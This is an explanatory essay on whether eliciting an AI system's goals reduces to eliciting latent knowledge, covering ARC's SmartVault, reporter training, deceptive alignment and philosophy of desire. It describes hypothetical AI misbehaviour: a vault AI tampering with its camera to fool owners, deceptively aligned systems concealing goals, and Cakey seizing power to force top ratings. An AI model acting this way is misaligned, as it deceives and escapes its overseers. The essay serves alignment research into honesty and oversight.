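# Whether eliciting an AI system's goals reduces to eliciting its latent knowledge

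## What it means to elicit knowledge and to elicit goals

An AI system can learn facts about the world that its developers cannot check, and it can come to pursue goals they never intended. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training such a system to report what it knows, including the facts its developers cannot check. If the system's goals are among the things it knows, a solution to ELK would seem to reveal them too, and the question is whether it would.

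"Latent" means out of the questioner's view. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. An AI system might, like Galle, have an instrument that its questioners lack. Or it might have the same data as they do but get more out of it, as when a drone streams its laser scans to a human who cannot read them.

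### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) was the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems act as people intend. The report introduced the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators, which combine in such complicated ways, that the owner cannot operate it and leaves the job to an AI. The owner can still watch the room through a camera.

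The AI is built around a trained model called the predictor. Given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera would show if the SmartVault carried out those actions. Nobody can follow the longer action sequences, so people instead judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the SmartVault searches through many candidate sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

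But a sequence can score well by tampering with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives lay readers a version in which someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so the footage looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. More cameras would catch the cruder tricks, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want to rely on that, because it might stop working against sophisticated enough plans and it commits the owner to adding sensors indefinitely to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system.

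They proposed to use the predictor itself. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, then something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering, because the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the photograph, though the report gives only informal tests for knowledge and no definition. So the designers add a second output head to the network, called the reporter. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but it answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", instead of producing footage. If the reporter were honest, people could reject every plan for which it answered "no" to that question, without understanding how the theft worked.

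To succeed, the system with its reporter must run about as fast as the original, do its old job about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train. Most importantly, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer. ARC wanted a method that would meet this standard regardless of how the predictor works internally.

### Why easy questions do not settle the matter

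The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases where people can be sure of the answers. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is blatant, and people watch the footage and write down what happened. Their answers serve as labels, and training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers fall short of the labels. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will go on to answer the hard ones honestly. There is some reason to expect this, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

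To see how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on some of the others, but that the two nets have different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack", while the predictor's variables record what is at every point $(x, y, z)$ in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers from what the predictor knows by finding the diamond among these points and converting its position into the person's terms. In its announcement of the report, ARC identified the core difficulty as learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

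Another possible reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person who saw the footage and the action sequence would conclude. It uses only those two inputs and does no translation.

Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $v$ for the footage and $a$ for the actions. The direct translator computes some function $T(z)$ and the human simulator computes $H(v, a)$. Over $n$ training questions with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss of a reporter $R$ is

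$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(R_i, y_i),$$

where $R_i$ is its answer to question $i$ and the penalty $\ell$ is zero when the answer matches the label. Each label is what a person concluded from the footage and the actions, so $H(v_i, a_i) = y_i$ by construction. On easy questions the person is right and so is the predictor, which gives $T(z_i) = y_i$ too. Both reporters have a loss of zero, and a procedure that only lowers loss has no grounds for choosing between them.

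| What happens in the vault | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft; diamond on the pedestal | "Yes, it is there" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft in full view of the camera | "No, it is gone" | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind flawless fake footage | None that anyone could trust | "No" | "Yes" |

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only in the last row, which is the row that matters and that training cannot include. Labeling mistakes make this worse, because if a person mislabels even one case, the human simulator copies the error and scores better than the direct translator, which is penalized for its correct answer.

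Better labels can resolve the ambiguity in more cases, but not in cases that no human understands. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result from inside knowledge. A reporter that imitates the watchers now gets some answers wrong. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that a watcher never thought of, that watcher sees nothing amiss. But a reporter that used human concepts more thoroughly, and checked all hundred, would match every label and still miss an attack that relies on some fact about transistors that no human understands. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the underlying constraint with a system that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can mark its answers about rainfall, which they measure, but if they have no record of sunshine,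 their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a direct translator, which translates a finished conclusion, may often be simpler than a human simulator, which imitates human thought. But Christiano and colleagues describe an artificial world, built on the cell patterns of Conway's Game of Life, in which the human simulator can be simpler. The world's inhabitants speak of objects while the predictor tracks individual cells, so a direct translator has to store the full cell pattern behind each kind of object. As the objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so past some size it is simpler than the direct translator.

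These counterexamples are theoretical. They show that training on easy questions can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. The three authors were fairly hopeful, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case. Researchers continued to use the pair of reporters after the contest for proposals that followed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which presents a method for training language models under oversight of varying quality, explains its problem in the same two terms.

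### Where the SmartVault gets its objective

The problem in this story does not depend on the SmartVault's goals. Its designers wrote the search to find actions whose predicted footage a model of human judgement scores well, so the system's objective is clear from its design. When the search settles on a plan that blinds the camera, it is doing what the designers told it to do, and they are missing a fact about the camera. The questions for the reporter are therefore about diamonds and lenses, and the authors count it as an advantage that these questions are not about what the AI is "trying" to do.

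Astral Codex Ten's popular retelling of ELK blurs the distinction between eliciting knowledge and eliciting goals. In its version, people pull a reward lever when the diamond appears safe and a punishment lever when it does not, and over millions of simulated burglaries the AI's behaviour shifts towards whatever earned reward. This system has no separate search with a score that one can look up, so the worry becomes whether training instilled the goal of keeping the diamond safe or of making people believe it is safe. A reader who first meets ELK this way could easily think it was always a problem about hidden goals.

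The change of subject is legitimate, though. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their problem carries over almost word for word to "model-free" agents, which learn directly from reward and do not plan with a separate predictor, and to any other system that acquires knowledge in training. Nobody has written down the objective that guides such an agent's choices, or even shown that it has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplies the usual terms. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a system. If the selected system itself searches over possible outputs, the criterion it uses for that search is its mesa-objective, which need only have produced good results in training. The system may not search at all, in which case it has no mesa-objective. Christiano and colleagues leave learned searches of this kind to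 an appendix of the ELK report, where they say they have very little idea how hard these will turn out to be.

### Three senses of "goal"

People use the word "goal" for at least three things in an AI system, and a method that uncovers one can miss the others.

A represented goal is an internal description of an outcome that the system uses to choose its actions. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for writing code. The team gave the model tasks with several steps, stopped it just before it wrote the next step, and read the output of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. At the indentation of the new line, three tokens (word fragments) before the code for the step began, a description decoded from those heads matched what the model went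 on to write over 90% of the time. The team also copied the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program, where it triggered the same operation, in different code, in up to 96% of cases. This shows that the encoding steers what the model does, which distinguishes a represented goal from a mere trace of one. The figures are somewhat generous because the judge, another language model, gave credit for partial matches. The goals are also small steps, such as "check for palindromes next", rather than lasting aims about the world.

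A dispositional goal is a pattern in what a system brings about across situations, whether or not anything inside it describes that outcome. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear-cut example, in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B steered through small mazes. Some mazes contained a key but no door for it to open. Although nobody had asked for the key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The pull was weak, since about 97% of the model's moves were optimal.

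The third and simplest sense is an instructed goal, which someone states to the model in its prompt. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studies such goals. For example, an agent that manages a stock portfolio might have instructions to maximise profits, and the experimenters check whether it later states that goal, a competing one such as low emissions, or a mixture of the two.

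All three can be present at once. The maze-running model had an instructed goal, to reach a marked square, and a slight disposition to go after keys. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate position of the marked square. That map belongs to the model's world model, the part that represents how things are and what would follow from each action. It is evidence of a represented goal only if the model uses it to choose its moves. The moves were broadly consistent with the map, which suggests that the model does use it, but this is weaker evidence than the transplant in the coding experiment.

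Philosophers have long disagreed about which sense of "goal" is the real one. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe one tradition that attributes goals to thermostats because doing so predicts their behaviour, and another that holds that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally. The choice of sense affects what eliciting a goal would involve. Whoever wrote the prompt already knows the instructed goal. A represented goal can be looked for in the network, since it is somewhere inside. A purely dispositional goal might show up only in a long record of behaviour, with nothing in the network for a reporter to translate.

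### What "reduces to" means

In mathematics and computer science, one problem reduces to another if any solution to the second can be turned into a solution to the first. Testing whether a number is prime reduces to factoring, because factoring 91 into 7 × 13 also shows that 91 is not prime. In the other direction, a test that returns "not prime" for 91 does not give its factors, and no one has found an efficient way to extract them from such tests. Christiano and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they imagine a system that devises an algorithm and runs it on an internal scratchpad. The system's own model and the algorithm might then both contain knowledge, and ELK for the whole system reduces to two smaller instances of ELK.

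The claim that eliciting goals reduces to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means that we could convert any solution to ELK into a method for finding out a system's goals. This includes a solution that meets the 2021 standard and answers only plain questions about the outside world.

The claim would also make ELK sufficient for eliciting goals but not necessary, since goals might be found by some other route, such as reading attention heads, while ELK in general stayed unsolved. A negative result about ELK therefore does not automatically apply to goals. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Extending that result to goals by this kind of argument would require the opposite reduction, a way of turning any method for eliciting goals into a method for eliciting knowledge.

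## The argument that a system which knows its goals could be made to report them

The argument for the reduction is that if a system knows its goals, a method that gets it to report everything it knows will get it to report those goals. Although this sounds true by definition, it depends on five premises, and a person could reject any one of them while accepting the other four.

1. There is a fact about what the system is trying to do.
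2. The system knows that fact.
3. A solution to ELK elicits whatever the system knows, including facts about itself.
4. Honesty that a system learns on questions people can check extends to questions about its goals.
5. Human concepts are good enough to express the answer.

A method that fully met ARC's 2021 standard would give honest answers even where nobody can check them, so if it also covered questions about goals, premise 4 would add nothing to premise 3. Premise 4 matters if the method covers only questions about the outside world, or if it falls short of the standard and relies on honesty carrying over from questions with known answers.

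### What makes the premises plausible

Anyone who worries about hidden goals already accepts something like premise 1. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a bucket. Its trainers think they have taught it to pick strawberries, but it may have learned another goal that earned the same rewards. That worry makes sense only if there is a fact about what the robot learned. That fact could be modest, since any system that behaves regularly has at least a dispositional goal. But the argument has to use "goal" in the same sense throughout. Someone could easily defend premise 1 with dispositional goals and premise 2 with represented ones, but then the two premises would be about different things.

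The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that the system knows its goal. The best support for this premise comes from what planning requires. A system that predicts the outcomes of several plans has to compare them by some criterion to prefer one, so that criterion must be present somewhere in its computation. If an obstacle then blocks the chosen plan, the system needs the criterion again to find another plan that serves the same end.

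A system that hides its goal from its overseers has to work out what they expect to see, keep its real goal separate from the one it displays, and judge when acting on the real one would give it away. If it lost track of the difference, it would either drop the real goal or expose it. So systems that hide their goals seem the most likely to know what those goals are, and they are also the systems whose goals people most want to know.

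The informal tests for knowledge in the ELK report support the same conclusion. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the computation that is robustly correlated with the fact in question, where that correlation helps explain why the system does well in training. A concealed aim could pass, because the system does well in training partly because it registers that openly pursuing the aim would reduce its reward. An aim that never made any difference during training would be less likely to pass, and only experiments can show which case existing models resemble.

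The wording of ARC's standard supports premise 3, that an ELK solution would cover facts about the system itself. The standard applies to any question in natural language and does not exclude questions about the system. Also, if an aim is somewhere in the computation that a reporter reads, it seems no less readable than the location of a diamond.

One of the report's borderline cases also supports this argument. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he replies "Paris". People explain this by saying that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly, which corresponds to something in Bob's brain even if nobody can say exactly what. Now suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and makes him say it. Christiano and colleagues hold that it would be unambiguously wrong to say Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.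 So they think at least some questions about why a mind did what it did have right answers. It would be odd if there were a fact, in the relevant sense, about why Bob said something but not about why the AI did, though the AI might find its own reasons harder to get at than those of someone it observes.

Premise 4 rests on the idea that honesty may be a single habit. If a system has learned to report what it believes, it would need extra machinery to make an exception for questions about itself. A bias toward simplicity would therefore disfavor the exception, as people hope it will disfavor the human simulator.

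Premise 5 requires less than it seems to, because overseers do not need a full description of the aim. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, meaning questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. In one of their examples, someone kidnaps a person and puts a lookalike in front of the camera. The AI only has to avoid claiming that this is the same person as yesterday. It does not have to explain how the swap happened, which might involve unfamiliar technology. By analogy, a system with a strange aim would only have to admit that its aim was not the one its developers intended, without explaining what the aim was.

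### Asking about a goal and training against deception

Christiano and his co-authors claim that the techniques that solve ELK would also help against deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim, and it acts on that aim once it is deployed. Their claim is easy to confuse with one they don't make, that we could simply ask the system what it is trying to do.

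Christiano and colleagues describe a thought experiment about Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes as 10s forever. To avoid this, they would use ELK to translate the knowledge behind Cakey's skill into human concepts. People with AI assistance would then use the translation to score predicted futures, and a new Cakey would train on those scores. But they concede that even if everyone carried out this plan perfectly, the danger would remain, because the new Cakey might be deceptively aligned. They do not suggest that, with ELK solved, someone could address this by asking the system what it wants.

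Instead they say that both problems call for regularizers that "prefer an 'honest' policy over a different policy that achieves the same loss". A regularizer is a term added to the training loss that penalizes some property of the model itself, such as its size or the time it takes, rather than its mistakes. With a regularizer $C$ of weight $\lambda$, training looks for the reporter that minimizes

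$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R).$$

The direct translator $T$ and the human simulator $H$ both have $L = 0$ on the easy questions, so training selects the direct translator only if $C(T) < C(H)$. The same comparison applies to two policies, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. One policy, $\pi_h$, pursues the intended objective, while the other, $\pi_d$, pursues another aim but behaves identically throughout training. Their losses are also equal, so the designers need $C(\pi_h) < C(\pi_d)$.

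This is a claim about shared technique, and it is weaker than it may sound. One regularizer in the report penalizes the reporter for computation time, including the time the predictor spends computing whatever the reporter reads. Like a preference for simplicity, this can fail if the predictor is complicated enough, because the human simulator may then take less time than the honest reporter. For policies, the comparison is between the computation needed to pursue the intended objective and the computation needed to have a different aim and work out that compliance serves it for now. A penalty could therefore favour the honest reporter and still favour the deceptive policy.

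If the technique did carry over, it would prevent training from producing the deceptive system, so there would be no hidden aim to ask about. Christiano and colleagues also suggest learning "what the agent knows" without learning the agent, through imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge or instructions that people can use to do the task themselves. That would also leave no agent to question. Asking about goals is useful when prevention has failed or nobody knows whether it worked. The technique could therefore carry over even if a system that knows its goals could not be made to report them, and the reverse is also possible.

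*Goal misgeneralization is ELK-hard* (Ram Bharadwaj, 2023) connects the two problems in a third way. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system carries an unintended goal from training into new situations. One remedy is to predict how the system would behave in those situations and train against the bad cases. But if the predictions leave out the evidence of misbehaviour, the training only removes the appearance of failure. The remedy therefore needs an honest description of what the system would do, which is hard to get for the same reasons as in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Because that description is about future behaviour, the remedy doesn't require the system to report its goals.

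### Who thinks asking would work

Collin Burns is the best-known researcher to prioritize making models honest. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and three co-authors, 2022) describes a method that searches a model's internal activity, without using labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A week after the paper appeared, Burns wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would feel "pretty optimistic about alignment" if developers could make models robustly honest in a way that scaled to superhuman systems. He thought that making a language model truthful captured much or most of the difficulty. His view is broader than the claim that people could ask a model about its goals, since honest answers about everything else would help too, but it would be strange to hold it and expect that honesty not to cover the model's own plans.

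Burns also assumed that the model does not actively try to obscure its representations, which limits how far his position supports the argument. The assumption allows for a model that says false things, since the truth might still be legible inside it, but excludes one that hides the truth there as well. He added that the paper does not show that the method can catch an actively deceptive model, such as a deceptively aligned one or an agent playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. His guess about how to catch one was that lying has to be deliberate, so a liar's internal activity should contain something that tracks when it is lying. This reasoning applies the argument from concealment to single statements instead of lasting aims.

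The blogger Robert_AIZI gave the plainest version of the claim in a review of the paper on LessWrong in December 2022. He thought that a solution to ELK would come close to solving AI safety, and that getting an honest answer to "are you planning to kill us?" would go "a long way". A commenter who liked the review replied that this would "miss 100% of the thoughts it does not think". The commenter was thinking of unplanned harm, as when a person accidentally steps on a bug.

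The reply is a good one, but it may not count against the argument. If the harm is an accident, then "no" is a true answer and the system has reported its goals correctly. The commenter has shown that knowing a system's plans is not enough to make it safe, which limits how useful the conclusion is. The reply is an objection to the argument only if trampling bugs is one of the system's goals in the dispositional sense. It would then be an objection to premise 2, because the system would have a goal it does not know about.

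Elsewhere in the same discussion, Robert_AIZI argued about premise 4, that honesty carries over from checkable questions. His review had warned that rewarding a system for reporting its beliefs accurately requires a judge who already knows those beliefs. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that reward shapes the computation inside a network and need not create a system that aims at reward. The commenter thought it plausible that occasional rewards for truthful answers would produce a model that reported its beliefs accurately. Robert_AIZI replied that the rewarded statements would have to be a representative sample. If people rewarded only what was easy to verify, the model might learn to answer simple factual questions correctly and make up the rest. The commenter may be right that a perfect judge is unnecessary, but that does not help much with goals, because questions about goals are the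 ones the sample is most likely to leave out.

### Which premise each objection denies

Robert_AIZI (2022) developed this doubt about premise 4 a few days later in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*. He points out that Burns and his co-authors scored their method against the right answers to ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The method might do worse on whether the AI is planning to kill everyone. Even on the ordinary tasks its accuracy was only 71%, and he asks whether anyone would stake humanity on a "no" with a 29% error rate. This was an early method and later ones may be more accurate, but they too might do worse on questions about an AI's plans than on the tasks used to test them.

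The ELK report's appendix on systems that carry out their own searches contains a more worrying reason to reject premise 4. Christiano and colleagues note that a powerful enough model probably "knows" whether an input could plausibly have come from its training set. If it reasons about how to achieve a low loss, it may behave quite differently on inputs that could not have. A question about a secret plan, asked by people who cannot check the answer, is that kind of input.

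One objection to premise 3 is that ELK was never meant to cover the system itself. The report's tests for knowledge require the question to be about something "out there" in the real world, and Christiano and colleagues list clarifying "agency" and defining "honesty" among the problems they are not working on. A method could pass all their tests and still guarantee nothing about goals. The SmartVault's design adds another difficulty, because its reporter reads the predictor, while a separate search chooses the plan. If that search were itself a clever learned system, it might know why it picked a plan when the predictor did not.

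Premise 3 could also fail if the method elicits something the model represents but does not itself believe. Robert_AIZI notes that language models are good at playing roles and could represent hundreds of points of view, each consistent enough to look like a set of beliefs. A method that found one of these might return an accurate account of what some character wants.

Someone who rejects premise 5 thinks that the system has an answer but that people lack the concepts for it. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question an AI that thinks in terms of viruses about miasma. They consider how the AI should reply to be more a philosophical problem than a machine learning one, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to give the question a definite answer. "Wanting" and "trying" could turn out to be just as vague when people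 apply them to a machine. Burns raised the related possibility that a system's concepts have no connection to language at all, and gave the example of MuZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level.

Premise 1 fails if nothing about the strawberry robot determines which of several goals it learned. Its rewards are consistent with all of them, and its later behaviour might not fit any of them well. A less drastic view is that there is a fact about which goal the robot learned, but only in the sense of how it tends to behave. Someone with this view accepts premise 1 but can still reject premise 2, because a system can follow a pattern without having any belief about it.

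## Whether a goal is something a system believes

A system might represent its goal and use it to choose every action without believing anything about it. This could happen if goals and beliefs are different kinds of state, as David Hume thought. He held that a true belief copies some part of the world and that a desire, which has no "representative quality", does not. If he was right, a method could elicit everything a system believes and still miss its goals.

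### Direction of fit

Philosophers now usually put Hume's idea in terms of direction of fit. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. The shopping list needs no correction, because the man's mistake was in what he bought. A belief, like the detective's record, ought to match the world, while a desire, like the shopping list, guides someone in changing it.

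In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a description of what each state does. On his account, a belief that $p$ tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-$p$, while a desire that $p$ tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to bring $p$ about. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes and criticises this account. Suppose the SmartVault's sensors show an empty pedestal. On Smith's account, a state that represents the diamond as being there was a belief if it goes away, and a goal if it stays and sets off a search for the thief.

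The goal of having the diamond on the pedestal is not false when the diamond is gone, so a reporter cannot find that goal by matching its answers to the diamond's location. But a system's belief that it has this goal would be true or false like any other belief. Direction of fit therefore does not settle whether systems know their goals. It implies only that a system could have a goal without knowing it.

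Smith's definition misclassifies some beliefs and desires. Sobel and Copp describe an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road. The perception has the content that the road is wet, but the driver has no tendency to stop believing it is dry. Some desires also behave the way the definition says beliefs do, such as a fair-weather fan's desire that the 49ers win, which disappears once she sees them losing. Smith could restrict the definition to perceptions that the person accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate means believing what it shows, so his definition of belief would be circular.

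The SmartVault case closely parallels the driver's. A predictor that has detected the photograph taped over the lens should continue to represent the diamond as gone even though the camera shows it in place. An experimenter who applied Smith's definition mechanically could mistake that representation for a goal of getting rid of the diamond.

Smith argued that no single state can have both directions of fit. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he was confusing two contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong may thereby want there to be less racism, but does not want racism to stop being wrong. One state could therefore match the world in one respect and move a person to change it in another. Smith could still argue that such states explain nothing beyond what separate beliefs and desires explain. Language models make the possibility harder to dismiss. Sen Sharma and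 colleagues decoded a coding model's next step just before the model wrote it. What they decoded could have been a forecast of the text or a goal for it, and it may have been both, since the model writes by predicting text.

These objections make direction of fit a poor definition, but a system's beliefs can fail to determine its goals even if nobody can define "belief" or "goal".

### Two systems with the same beliefs

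Suppose two systems can each run the SmartVault. They share one world model, so they agree about what would follow from every action, and each chooses the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the world model assigns to outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the score of that outcome. An outcome includes both whether the diamond is safe and whether the camera shows it. One system's score, $U_S$, is 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise. The other system's score, $U_C$, is 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 otherwise. Each expected score is therefore a probability.

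| Action | Probability that the diamond is safe | Probability that the camera shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tamper with the camera | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The system that scores safety guards the diamond, for an expected score of 0.90. The system that scores the camera image tampers, for 0.99.

A perfect reporter attached to the shared world model would answer every question about the vault identically for both systems. Asked what tampering would do, for example, it would say that the diamond would probably be lost and that the footage would almost certainly still show it. Let $g$ be any procedure that takes the beliefs in $P$ and returns a goal. Both systems have the same $P$, so $g(P)$ is the same for both. Their goals differ, so $g(P)$ must be wrong about at least one of them.

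If ELK covers only the world model, this example is enough to refute the reduction. It requires only that someone could change $U$ without changing $P$. The SmartVault's design allows that, because its designers could replace the model of human judgement without changing the predictor.

A system's beliefs would still be useful evidence about its goal. If overseers see only that the system tampered, they can't tell which of two explanations is right. It may score outcomes by the camera image, or it may score them by the diamond's safety and mistakenly believe that tampering has a 0.95 chance of protecting the diamond. An honest reporter would rule out the mistake by reporting that the system put that chance at only 0.20. But the overseers also need to know what the system chose, so its beliefs alone don't reveal its goal.

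### Beliefs about its own choices

A defender of the reduction can object that two systems with different goals would also differ in some beliefs, because they would expect themselves to act differently. The choice rule above does not require such expectations, since it uses the probability of each outcome given an action, but not the probability that the system will take that action. A system that plans many steps ahead may need them, because the value of an action now may depend on what the system does later. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that evaluates possible worlds by imagining future copies of itself that are carrying out similar searches. If the two vault systems planned this way, one would predict that its later copies will guard the diamond, and the other that its later copies will tamper. A reporter could tell the systems apart by eliciting those predictions, provided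 that the systems predict themselves well, which would have to be tested by experiment.

However, several goals can lead to the same prediction. Suppose a system's score combines safety and the camera image, with weight $w$ on the image:

$$U_w = (1-w)\,U_S + w\,U_C.$$

Guarding has an expected score of 0.90 whatever the weight $w$ on the image. Tampering has an expected score of $0.20(1-w) + 0.99w = 0.20 + 0.79w$, which exceeds 0.90 only when $w$ is above about 0.886. A system with 80% of its weight on the image therefore guards the diamond and can truthfully say that it will, just like a system with no weight on the image.

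The difference appears if tampering becomes safer. If the diamond would survive tampering with probability 0.60, tampering has an expected score of $0.60 + 0.39w$, or 0.912 when $w = 0.8$, and the system tampers. Overseers could ask about this situation in advance, and each such question would rule out more possible goals. But they would have to think of the right situations, and the system would need accurate beliefs about what it would do in situations it has never faced. It doesn't need those beliefs to choose well in its current situation.

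### Reading the scoring function

A simpler response is to let the reporter read the whole network, including the part that computes $U$. ARC's formal statement of the problem permits this, because it covers any architecture trained on any loss. A reporter that could find $U$ could easily tell the two vault systems apart.

But the reporter would then be reporting something other than a belief, and ARC's standard rules out an answer only if the system knows a better one. A system that uses $U$ without having any belief about it knows no better answer, so the reporter could describe the system's goal wrongly and still meet the standard. The same is true if training produces a search inside the network with a score that nobody wrote.

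ELK would still help with part of the task. A learned scoring function might depend on what is at millions of points in space and have no term for diamonds. Saying in English what it rewards would require translating those points into human concepts, as the direct translator does. Researchers had worked on this kind of translation for years under the name ontology identification, mostly to express goals stated in human concepts in terms of an AI's model. The reverse mapping could put an AI's goal into words, once someone had found the scoring function and established that it drove the system's choices.

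### Whether desires are beliefs about what is good

On one old view, to desire something is to believe that it is good, so a goal is a kind of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) suggests that Socrates may have held this view. Its example of what makes the view appealing is that someone who judges it would be good to go to a parents' meeting at school seems to need nothing more to be motivated to go. If the view is right, the two vault systems do not share all their beliefs, because one believes that a safe diamond is good and the other believes that a picture of a diamond is good. A complete reporter would reveal this difference.

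Philosophers more commonly hold that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. In a counterexample to this view, Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault and who, out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault. But the view that desires are beliefs about the good has difficulty explaining animals' desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet they do not seem to represent anything as good. Similarly, the SmartVault's search ranks predicted footage by a number, which requires no concept of goodness.

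The best-known argument against treating desires as beliefs comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, a reprint of a paper from 1988, defends Hume's position that desire alone moves us, and that our beliefs only guide us in serving our desires. He put one version of the opposing view into the language of decision theory so that he could test it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out the argument. For every proposition $A$ there is supposed to be another, $\mathring{A}$, which we can read as "$A$ is good", such that every rational agent satisfies

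$$V(A) = P(\mathring{A}).$$

$V(A)$ is how strongly the agent desires $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P(\mathring{A})$ is how confident the agent is that $A$ is good.

The equation has to remain true as the agent learns things. Suppose the agent learns that $A$ is true, and suppose, as Lewis did, that this does not change how desirable $A$ is. $V(A)$ then stays the same, so $P(\mathring{A})$ must stay the same too. This gives

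$$P(\mathring{A} \mid A) = P(\mathring{A}),$$

which means that learning $A$ can never make the agent more or less confident that $A$ is good.

Ordinary learning can break that rule. Let $A$ be "the vault stays locked tonight", and suppose the agent learns that at least one of $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ is true. This eliminates the last case in the table below, and the agent scales up the probabilities of the other three so they sum to 1.

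| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, and that would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Locked, and that would not be good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not locked, though that would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not locked, and locking it would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |

Before the agent learns this, $P(\mathring{A})$ is 0.60 and $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$ is $0.30/0.50$, which is also 0.60. Afterwards, $P(\mathring{A})$ is 0.75, but $P(\mathring{A} \mid A)$ is $0.375/0.625$, which is still 0.60. The agent would have to desire $A$ to degree 0.75 and to degree 0.60 at once. Lewis concluded that we should give up the equation and keep the standard rules for revising beliefs.

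The main reply is that his assumption about desirability was wrong. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that it conflicts with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the version Lewis was using. On Jeffrey's usual interpretation, $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be. A tautology $T$ is never news, so $V(T)$ stays constant, and for any proposition $B$

$$V(T) = P(B)\,V(B) + P(\neg B)\,V(\neg B).$$

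As $P(B)$ approaches 1, $V(B)$ must therefore approach $V(T)$. Suppose, for example, that $V(T)$ is 0 and that the news that the diamond is safe is always worth 20 points more than the news that it is not. If the owner thinks the diamond is safe with probability $p$, the good news is worth $20(1-p)$, which is 10 points when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.2 points when $p$ is 0.99. A proposition's desirability depends on how probable it already seems, so learning $A$ can change $V(A)$, and Lewis's derivation fails.

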